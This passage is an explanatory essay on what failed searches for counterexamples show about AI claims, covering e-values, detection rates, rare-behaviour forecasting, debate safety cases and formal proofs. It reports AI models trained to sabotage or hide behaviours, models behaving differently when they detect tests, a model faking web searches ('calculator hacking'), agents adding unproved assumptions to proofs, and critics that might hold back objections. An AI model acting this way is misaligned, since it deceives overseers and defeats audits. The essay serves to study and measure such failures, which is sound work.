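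POPPER is designed to refute the null hypothesis, which here is that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, rather than the hypothesis itself. Each analysis produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

Simply running tests until one gives a low p-value would be misleading. If a researcher runs five independent tests and accepts any p-value below 0.1, a true null hypothesis fails at least one of them 41% of the time. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The conversion is

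$$e = \kappa\,p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1,$$

where κ is a constant fixed in advance. With κ = ½, which matches the published example, this becomes $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, and smaller p-values give larger e-values.

An e-value is like the result of a bet against the null hypothesis. A gambler starts with \$1 and stakes everything on each test in turn, so the results multiply. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching \$10 is at most 10%. In general,

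$$P(\text{the product ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) calls this Ville's inequality and uses the same theory to stop AI agents early when their work seems to be going wrong. The word "ever" matters because it means POPPER can check the total after each test and decide whether to continue.

The tests of the ZAP70 hypothesis went as follows, with a target of 10% false positives and therefore a threshold of 10.

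| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gene activity that rises and falls with the pathway's genes | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Inherited variants that affect ZAP70 activity | none | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Rare variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The third test produced no p-value, and the published total implies that POPPER counted it as 0.5. The final product is well above 10, so POPPER rejected the null hypothesis.

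Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of real datasets, which destroys any relationship between the columns. They used DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from six fields, and two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. The target false positive rate was again 10%.

| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
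|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without its relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| A standard way of combining p-values (Fisher's method) | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER also accepted 58 to 64% of the true hypotheses. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who tested interleukin-2 hypotheses did about as well, though the comparison was too small to reveal modest differences. POPPER was 9.7 times faster than they were. These figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the results depended heavily on the model. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-positive rate for interleukin-2 was 78%.

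### Weak, irrelevant and invalid tests

Several weak tests can combine into strong evidence, but only if each test would still be valid given everything the earlier tests revealed. A p-value of 0.1 gives an e-value of only 1.58, but multiplying six such e-values gives 15.6. Multiplying the e-values from three runs of one analysis on the same data, each with a p-value of 0.05, gives 2.24 × 2.24 × 2.24 = 11.2, although the second and third runs added nothing. Averaging the e-values is safe in that case and gives 2.24.

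A low product doesn't show that the null hypothesis is true. Ten tests with p-values of 0.5 give a product of about 0.03, but this could happen because there was no effect or because the datasets were too small to reveal one. POPPER failed to accept over a third of the true hypotheses, so a hypothesis it doesn't accept may still be true.

Irrelevant tests are worse because they can produce strong evidence for the wrong conclusion. The error bound assumes that if ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, every smaller null hypothesis that POPPER tests is also true. Suppose the agent tests whether ZAP70 is more active in immune cells than elsewhere. It could be, even if the gene has no effect on interleukin-2. The test would then give a tiny p-value and a huge e-value, and no later calculation would correct the mistake.

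POPPER tries to prevent this with a relevance check, in which an AI model rates whether each test follows from the main hypothesis. The table shows how much the check helps, but it is not strict enough. The model rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied, while human reviewers passed 77%.

The same doubt applies to the gene activity test in the example, because the activity of two genes can rise and fall together when both respond to a third. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that POPPER's tests only analyse existing data, and calls for AI agents to design new experiments that can distinguish between rival explanations.

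The p-values may also be wrong, in which case e-values calculated from them carry no guarantee. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 425 statistical tasks from economics, biology and medicine. In one task, GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme data points that could distort the result, but still used a method sensitive to them and reported a highly significant relationship. A rank-based method found no significant relationship. The code ran without errors, so checking only for crashes would have missed the problem.

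### Testing many patterns at once

A critic that studies an AI model may propose dozens of patterns, and some will look convincing by chance. Madras and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are false. They start from an existing rule for K patterns with one e-value each. To keep the false discovery rate at or below α, the rule reports the k patterns with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the smallest of those e-values is at least K/(kα).

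With 20 patterns and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the critic can report a single pattern if its e-value is at least 200, or five patterns if each has an e-value of at least 40. For the search methods with false discovery rates of 40 to 95%, the rule lowered the rate to around the 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true patterns found by 36% on average for the same number of queries to the model.

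Madras and colleagues recover some of this loss with a method called DISCO. The older rule requires the critic to set a maximum number of patterns in advance, and setting it too high makes every pattern harder to report. DISCO instead uses the number of patterns the critic actually tested, but it limits how much of the results the critic may see while choosing what to test next.

The guarantee also requires testing each pattern on data that was not used to find it. When Madras and colleagues added the older rule to an existing search method, they used half of the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them.

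## What a search that finds nothing shows

When a critic uses up its budget without finding a counterexample, the claim becomes more credible, but how much more depends on the critic's detection rate. Let π be the probability before the search that the claim is false, and d the detection rate. If the claim is false, the search fails with probability 1 − d. If the claim is true, the search always fails, provided the judge never accepts a bad counterexample. Bayes' rule then gives

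$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{failed search}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose 30 of 100 similar claims are false. A critic with a 60% detection rate refutes 18 of the false claims and misses 12, so 12 of the 82 surviving claims, or 15%, are false. A critic with a 9% detection rate, about the best on REFUTE in early 2025, refutes about three, and 28% of the surviving claims are false.

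| Probability that the claim is false before the search | After a failed search, d = 9% | d = 60% | d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 28% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 48% | 29% | 5% |

The best source for π is usually the proposer's record on earlier claims of the same kind.

### Searching again

Suppose a second critic also has a 60% detection rate and misses errors independently of the first. It refutes about seven of the 12 false claims that remain, which lowers the share of false claims to 6%.

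Running the first critic again achieves less. Suppose it refutes two thirds of false claims 90% of the time and the other third never, which still gives a detection rate of 60%. Of the 12 false claims that survive its first search, ten are claims it can never refute and two are claims it usually refutes but missed. A second run would probably refute both of those, but the share of false claims among the survivors would fall only from 15% to 13%. Even a thousand more runs would leave ten false claims among the 80 survivors, or 12.5%.

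In general, let q be the critic's chance of refuting a particular false claim in one run. Its average chance of missing twice is

$$\mathbb{E}[(1-q)^2] = (1-d)^2 + \text{Var}(q),$$

while two independent critics both miss with probability $(1-d)^2$. The more the critic's success varies from claim to claim, the less a repeat is worth.

A second critic can therefore be useful even if it is worse overall. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and had an AI agent try to identify them. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also read transcripts from an auditing tool called Petri, it succeeded in only 30.9%. But its results on individual behaviours were very different:

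| Hidden behaviour | Chat access only | With Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal Welfare" | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| "Defer To Users" | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

Someone who had already searched with only chat access would learn more about deference by running the Petri version than by running the same agent again.

### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

One way to estimate d is to plant errors. *calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, proposes doing this for safety tests of AI models, because a 97% pass rate means little unless we know how many faults the test would catch. It also suggests varying the strength of each fault, for example by making a model flatter users in anywhere from 5% to 50% of its answers, to find the weakest fault the test detects.

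Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested this with AI models that review chip designs. Twelve models each reviewed two versions of the same 42 designs, one with a real bug that another AI model had made while writing the design and one with a small artificial change. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in nine of 504. A likely reason is that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, such as a comparison sign, while a real one sits in code that looks right throughout.

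That difference matters even though both detection rates are high. With a 30% prior, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a bug to 0.8% using the detection rate for planted bugs, but only to 2.3% using the rate for real ones. The reviewers also rejected over a fifth of the correct designs. Because correct designs are approved less often, approval is slightly weaker evidence of correctness, which raises the 2.3% to about 3%.

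*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found the same pattern in AI systems that review scientific papers. All of them did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model inserted. The bias can also go the other way. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes earlier research on software tests in which carefully selected automatic changes were a good guide to real faults, while faults that people inserted by hand made the tests look worse than they were.

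How a behaviour was planted also affects whether a search finds it. In *AuditBench*, the best tool raised the agent's success rate to 58% overall. The rate reached 87% on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool gave little or no benefit on models trained on example conversations and then given the more effective training against confessing.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even when the critic finds everything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly. But a method that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three 5% of the time. These saboteurs also hadn't learned to hide, so the result is only weak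 evidence that the audit would catch ones that had.

The automated auditor's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged clear examples from the other two in individual transcripts, but these were lost when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts. A search can therefore find a counterexample and still report nothing, so the test should measure the whole process, including the final report.

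The best check on planted errors is a set of natural errors found another way, such as through customer complaints. If the critic catches a smaller share of those, the lower rate is safer to use.

### Random samples and adversarial searches

A failed search can also be a random sample that contains no bad cases. If a share r of all cases is bad, n random cases include none with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

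$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a checker finds no leaks of private data in 300 random chatbot conversations, then by the rule of three the leak rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the checker detects every leak. If it detects only 60%, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

A limit of 1% is far from "never", since it allows up to 10,000 leaks in a million conversations.

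An adversarial search might find a leak too rare to turn up in such a sample, because the critic chooses cases where a leak seems likely. But if the critic tries 300 prompts and finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because those prompts aren't a random sample of what users write. We can infer that ordinary prompts are even safer than those 300 only if the critic did choose the riskiest ones.

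A report should therefore give the two results separately. "No leaks in 5,300 conversations" would be misleading if 300 were random and a critic chose the other 5,000. A better report would give the 1% limit from the random sample and the critic's measured detection rate for the rest.

Fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, fall between the two. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a fuzzing campaign provides if it finds no bugs. *STADS* (2018) addresses this by estimating the chance that the next input will reveal something new, such as an unseen path through the program. The Good-Turing estimator calculates this chance by dividing the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of inputs. If five paths have been seen exactly once in ten million inputs, the estimate is five in ten million.

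If every bug would show up as something new, this also gives a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. But that chance is per fuzzer input, not per user, and people who use or attack the software may try very different inputs.

### Popper, Mayo and Bayes

Philosophers disagree about what a failed search shows. Popper called a claim "corroborated" if it survives serious attempts to refute it. Corroboration describes how well the claim has stood up to past tests, not how likely it is to be true. Popper argued that a universal law about infinitely many cases has a probability of zero. In the formula above, π would then be 1, and no failed search could lower it. A Bayesian, by contrast, has to start with some chance that the law is true.

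The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), counts a passed test as evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim's flaws. Her criterion relies mainly on the detection rate and doesn't use the prior. How severe a test is depends on the flaw in question. A random sample of 300 conversations with no leaks is a severe test of "fewer than 1% of conversations contain a leak", but not of "no conversation contains a leak".

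The accounts give different verdicts on the same failed search when the prior is extreme:

| Prior that the claim is false | Detection rate | Bayesian verdict | Mayo's verdict | Popper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 99% likely to be true | Hardly tested | Hardly corroborated |
| 99% | 95% | Still 83% likely to be false | Passed a severe test | Well corroborated so far |

The philosopher Colin Howson and others have used cases like the one in the second row to argue that ignoring the prior is a mistake. Mayo replies that a claim shouldn't be marked down because of the population it comes from. For someone who accepts many claims from the same AI system, the Bayesian seems right, because the formula gives the share of accepted claims that are false. But readers have different priors, so the critic's report should give the detection rate and let each reader supply a prior.

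Popper and the Bayesian also disagree about bold claims. "All 1,000 contracts comply" can never be more probable than "at least 950 comply", because the first claim implies the second. But Popper would give the bolder claim more credit for surviving a hard search, since it could have failed in more ways. This may justify preferring bold claims in science, but it's a poor reason to rely on one when the weaker claim would be enough.

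Mayo holds that passing a severe test is a reason to infer that a claim is true. Popper would also act on the best-tested claim, but he denied that its record of passing tests shows it will hold up in the future.

### Claims that a model never does something

"This model never gives instructions for making a weapon" is a claim about every possible prompt. It also covers every possible response to each prompt, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that produces refusals in all 100 attempts may still produce the instructions once in 10,000.

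Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures before they happen. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples, suggests that for large n, Q(n) often rises linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger n.

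The exponent of the probability therefore shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of about $10^{-2.7}$ (0.2%) for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.8}$ (1.7%) for 100,000.

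Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

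The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of over a thousand on average, though these large errors were mostly for very small probabilities. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. Their largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular models receive billions of queries.

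Searching directly for prompts that cause the behaviour can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss common failures if it covers the wrong kind of prompt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures rare behaviour in another way. It estimates the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful answer by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model and then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model writes a harmful answer 10% of the time, but the original is a thousand times less likely to write the same text, the estimate for the original is 0.01%. The method can estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

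*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) combines a search with a probability estimate. The method keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, such as the top tenth, generates variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. After four rounds, the remaining prompts represent about the most extreme one in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The method works with as few as 200 responses. However, its prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

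In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to use realistic conversations instead. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next response. Most of their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

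Williams and colleagues also registered a testable version of a "never" claim, that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in at least 0.00286% of GPT-5.4's responses. They derived this threshold from a sample of about 700,000 responses, in which behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times with a probability of 0.5%. If up to ten new kinds occurred at that rate or higher, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times would be at most 5%.

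The audit of real conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour. This supports the claim only if the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times, which Williams and colleagues assumed. Their main evidence is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was a single, fairly common behaviour. They also point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

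Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. An AI classifier labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. If a model can detect tests, a search that finds no counterexample may show only how the model behaves in tests.

### What debate must assume about the search

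If the critic in a debate raises no objection, that counts in the proposer's favour. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one in this paper is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

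| Assumption | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best play | The critic hasn't learned to find the flaws |
| Neither debater avoids strategies that would earn a high reward | The critic could find a flaw but keeps quiet |
| No flaw is too hard for both debaters to locate | The critic knows that there is a flaw but can't point to it |
| Human judgement is reliable enough on the questions that reach it | The judge rejects a real flaw |
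| Small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion | An honest debate may end without an answer |

The second assumption is the hardest to test with planted errors, because a critic that deliberately holds back might report the planted errors and ignore the real ones. Buhl and colleagues call for "exploration guarantees", evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to train the critic further while keeping the proposer fixed. If the proposer's reward then drops sharply, the critic hadn't been raising some objections before. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees, and that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

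Before anyone uses one of the agent's research papers, a checker trained for the purpose debates it several times, and the paper must pass every time. If each debate independently missed 40% of false papers, only about 1% would pass all five of five debates. But the same checker has the same blind spots in every debate, so the real figure could be much closer to 40%.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument only puts an upper limit on how often the agent is wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict it to settings where a few bad actions can't cause unacceptable harm.

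### Reporting a failed search

An honest report gives readers what they need to do the update themselves. This example is for a company's support chatbot:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In English conversations on the support site, this version of the chatbot never reveals another customer's address |
| Critic | One AI model from a different developer, with access to the chatbot's instructions |
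| Budget | 5,000 conversations of up to 20 messages each |
| Who ruled on cases | A script that compares every address with the customer database |
| Measured detection rate | 42 of 60 planted faults (70%, with a 95% interval from 57% to 80%); 5 of 10 faults from old complaints |
| Result of the search | No valid counterexample; three rejected ones attached |
| Random sample | No leaks in 3,000 conversations from last month, so the rate was probably below 0.1% |
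| Regions not searched | Other languages, uploaded images and conversations of more than 20 messages |

The planted faults are altered versions of the chatbot that leak addresses under certain conditions, and the critic had the same budget for each as in the real search. A reader who initially thought the claim 30% likely to be false would lower that to 11% using the rate for planted faults, or to 18% using the rate for old complaints. Neither figure covers the regions the critic didn't search. For those, the reader should stay close to 30% or ask for a narrower claim that leaves them out.

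## Confirming a universal claim by proof or questioning

A failed search for counterexamples always leaves some doubt about a universal claim. A proof can remove that doubt if the cases have enough in common for one argument to cover them all. If a proof is too long to read, a weak checker can sometimes become almost certain that the claim is true by asking a powerful prover a few random questions.

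### One argument for every case

Suppose a program sorts a list by sorting everything except the last number, then inserting that number where it belongs. Two facts prove that it sorts every list correctly:

1. It sorts the empty list correctly.
2. If it sorts every list of n numbers correctly, it also sorts every list of n + 1 numbers correctly, because inserting a number in the right place keeps the list in order.

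Together these cover lists of every length, even if nobody has ever run the program.

People make mistakes in proofs, so some write their proofs for a proof assistant such as Lean. The author, who may be an AI, writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The result is a certificate that others can accept without trusting the author. Certificates can be very long, like the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples.

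### Formalising the classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians break finite groups down into "simple" groups, much as they break whole numbers down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is the universal claim that every such group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

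In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result has about 43.1 million lines. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 31 contributors but does not give the project's cost.

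The agents sometimes proved the wrong thing. Early on, they kept adding assumptions that nobody had proved, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). An extra assumption narrows a claim, just as monster-barring does, but the proof checker Lean accepted these proofs because each conclusion followed from its assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on the added assumptions.

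The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as typing errors and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 "noteworthy deviations" that it had to resolve. One lemma stated that two quantities are always equal, but an agent found a group for which one was 1 when it should have been 2.

The most serious error was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. One step assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always produces another member of the family, but the agents found a case where it doesn't. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was flawed. Axiom consulted two experts in the field and proved the theorem another way.

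The classification of finite simple groups is true, so no critic, however good, would have found a group missing from its list. Critics can still be useful when a claim is true if they also look for counterexamples to the steps of its proof.

### Whether the theorem matches the claim

A proof that Lean accepts settles a claim only if the formal statement matches the claim, as the dispute over Connes's conjecture showed. Suppose the theorem about the sorting program is only that its output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that, so the theorem must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

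Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a similar example. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous, because the proof will still succeed.

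The definitions that matter for the classification take up about 5,600 lines. The post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and it considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, since a missing group would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that each definition is narrow enough, because the theorem would be true but worthless if one entry were defined so loosely that it matched every simple group.

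Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the main result at all. Xena reports this for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated these results, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did. Liu mentions a dispute over OpenAI's result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force. The result has a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines, but critics questioned whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one.

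Making the statement easy to inspect is a sensible precaution. *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026) puts its formal theorem in a separate file that uses only Lean's standard mathematical library and one definition copied from a public collection. Readers can check that file without reading the proof. Someone other than the proposer should check it against the claim as it was written before the search.

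Running the check can also require a powerful computer. The Xena post describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The sum-check protocol

Some true claims may have no proof short enough for the checker, but a prover with enough computing power can still convince the checker by answering unpredictable questions. The basic method is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990.

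Suppose a delivery company has two rules: a parcel with medicine needs a signature, and a parcel that needs a signature must have tracking. The claim is that every parcel with medicine that follows both rules has tracking. Let x, y and z stand for medicine, signature and tracking, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, which gives eight kinds of parcel.

To turn the claim into arithmetic, replace "not a" with 1 − a, "a and b" with ab, and "if a then b" with 1 − a(1 − b). A counterexample is a parcel that follows both rules and has medicine but no tracking, which gives

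$$g(x,y,z) = \bigl(1 - x(1-y)\bigr)\bigl(1 - y(1-z)\bigr)\,x\,(1-z).$$

This polynomial is 1 for a counterexample and 0 for any other parcel, so adding up its eight values counts the counterexamples. The prover has to show that the total is 0. It does so in three rounds:

1. The prover adds up g over both values of y and both values of z, leaving x as a variable, and sends the resulting polynomial in x. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, then picks a random number from 0 to 100 to replace x.
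2. The prover does the same for y, with x fixed at that number. The values at 0 and 1 must now add up to what the first polynomial gives at the checker's number.
3. The prover does the same for z. The checker picks a last random number and calculates g itself at the three numbers.

If the checker happens to pick 5, 3 and 7, the exchange goes as follows.

| Variable | Prover's polynomial | Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Value there |
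|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | $x - x^2$ | 0 | 5 | −20 |
| y | $-25y^2 + 45y - 20$ | −20 | 3 | −110 |
| z | $-165z^2 + 275z - 110$ | −110 | 7 | −6,270 |

Each sum matches the value in the row above. The checker then calculates g(5, 3, 7) = 11 × 19 × 5 × (−6) = −6,270. This matches the last value, so the checker accepts the claim.

Now suppose the second rule doesn't exist. A parcel with medicine and a signature but no tracking is then a counterexample, so the true total is 1 and the correct first polynomial is $2x - x^2$. A prover that wants to hide this has to send a different polynomial, such as $x - x^2$. The two polynomials agree only at x = 0. If the checker picks 5, the true value is −15 but the prover's polynomial gives −20, so the prover must lie again in the next round. Unless the checker happens to pick a number where the false and true polynomials agree in one of the rounds, its own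 calculation will expose the lie.

In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With n variables, degree at most d in each, and N numbers to choose from,

$$P(\text{the checker accepts a false claim}) \le \frac{nd}{N}.$$

In the example this is 3 × 2 / 101, or about 6%. With a billion numbers to choose from, it is six in a billion.

This works because a single counterexample changes the polynomial almost everywhere. There may be only one counterexample among the $2^n$ original cases, but almost any random number reveals its effect.

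The checker reads n short polynomials and calculates g once. The prover has to add up about $2^n$ values unless it finds a shortcut. For 30 variables that is about a billion values, which is easy for a computer, but for 300 it is impossible. A shortcut that worked for every formula would make such questions easy in general, because the checker could use it too.

In 1992, Adi Shamir extended the method to every question in PSPACE, a result called IP = PSPACE (IP stands for "interactive proof"). A single untrusted prover can therefore settle the same questions as two all-powerful debaters, so a second AI is not strictly necessary for formal claims.

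Unlike a Lean proof, a record of the exchange doesn't convince anyone else, because a prover that knew the numbers in advance could have faked it.

The protocol also needs an open formula, one that the checker can read and calculate for any numbers. The checker had to calculate g(5, 3, 7), although no parcel has a medicine value of 5. There is no such formula when a lawyer decides whether a contract is fair, because the lawyer can judge contract 17 and contract 18 but not a mathematical mixture of the two.

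### A single prover and a human judge

Chen and colleagues found two conditions under which a single prover can still convince a checker when the computation consults a judge. One is that the conclusion is robust, which means that changing up to a share ε of the judge's answers never changes it. Their simplest procedure for this case has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the judge with its answer. It sends the checker a short code, called a hash, that fixes the list.
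2. The prover uses cryptography to show that a list with that code leads to the claimed result.
3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the prover to reveal them.
4. The checker puts those questions to the judge and accepts if all the answers match.

If more than a share ε of the answers are wrong, the sample has a less than 14% chance of missing every wrong answer, and repeating the procedure lowers that chance. If fewer are wrong, the conclusion is correct anyway. The guarantee assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give slower procedures that don't need this assumption.

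Suppose everyone knows that either at least 960 of 1,000 contracts comply or fewer than 900 do. If fewer than 900 comply, the prover would have to give at least 61 wrong answers to claim that at least 960 do, and 50 random checks would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. This is much like the chatbot test with committed labels, but the new procedure also works when the list is far too long to read, and later questions can depend on earlier answers.

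The claim "All 1,000 contracts comply" can't meet this condition, because changing a single answer reverses the conclusion. Li and colleagues show that robust conclusions are a special case of the low-sensitivity arguments their debate can handle, so neither approach can handle universal claims about unrelated cases. The gap between 900 and 960 is needed for the same reason as the margin in the chatbot test.

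The other condition is that the judge's answers all follow one polynomial of low degree. The checker then needs to ask the judge only once, at a random point, because a wrong answer anywhere would change the polynomial almost everywhere, as in sum-check. Universal claims can meet this condition, but human judgement almost certainly doesn't. Chen and colleagues suggest using a database instead, because any table of zeros and ones can be extended to such a polynomial. However, calculating the polynomial's value at a random point generally requires reading every entry in the table, so the checker needs someone trustworthy to calculate it.

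Chen and colleagues haven't tested their procedures in practice or determined which realistic tasks are robust. Surveys and reviews of many studies will often be robust if the result isn't close, but safety claims with the word "never" will not be.

### A person questioning one model

Most people who doubt an AI system's answer ask it more questions. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out what such questioning can establish. Their main example is a conference organiser who asks a language model to defend its claim that a schedule has no conflicts.

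The organiser first lists every requirement, for instance that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule. If there are J requirements and the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, a schedule with a conflict passes a round with probability at most

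$$\bar q = 1 - \frac{c}{J}.$$

Each passed check multiplies the evidence by $1/\bar q$, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the product reaches 1/δ. The chance of accepting a bad schedule is then at most δ, no matter how the model adapts its answers. The proof uses Ville's inequality, as POPPER does.

With 20 requirements, c = 95% and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 62 passed checks, while reading the whole list takes only 20. Random questions about unrelated requirements therefore save nothing here. Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a good schedule by mistake. If the model always answers well, the theory guarantees only a 4% chance that a good schedule passes all 62 checks ($0.95^{62}$).

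The method does much better when one error affects many possible checks. Suppose a model multiplies two tables of numbers (matrices) A and B and claims that every entry of the result C is right. A test invented by Rūsiņš Freivalds picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix},$$

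where the 51 should be 50. The test finds the error whenever the second number in r is 1, which is half the time. For any wrong C of any size, it finds an error at least half the time.

| Check | Person's reliability | Passes needed for δ = 5% | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 requirements | 95% | 62 | 4% |
| One of 20 requirements | 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
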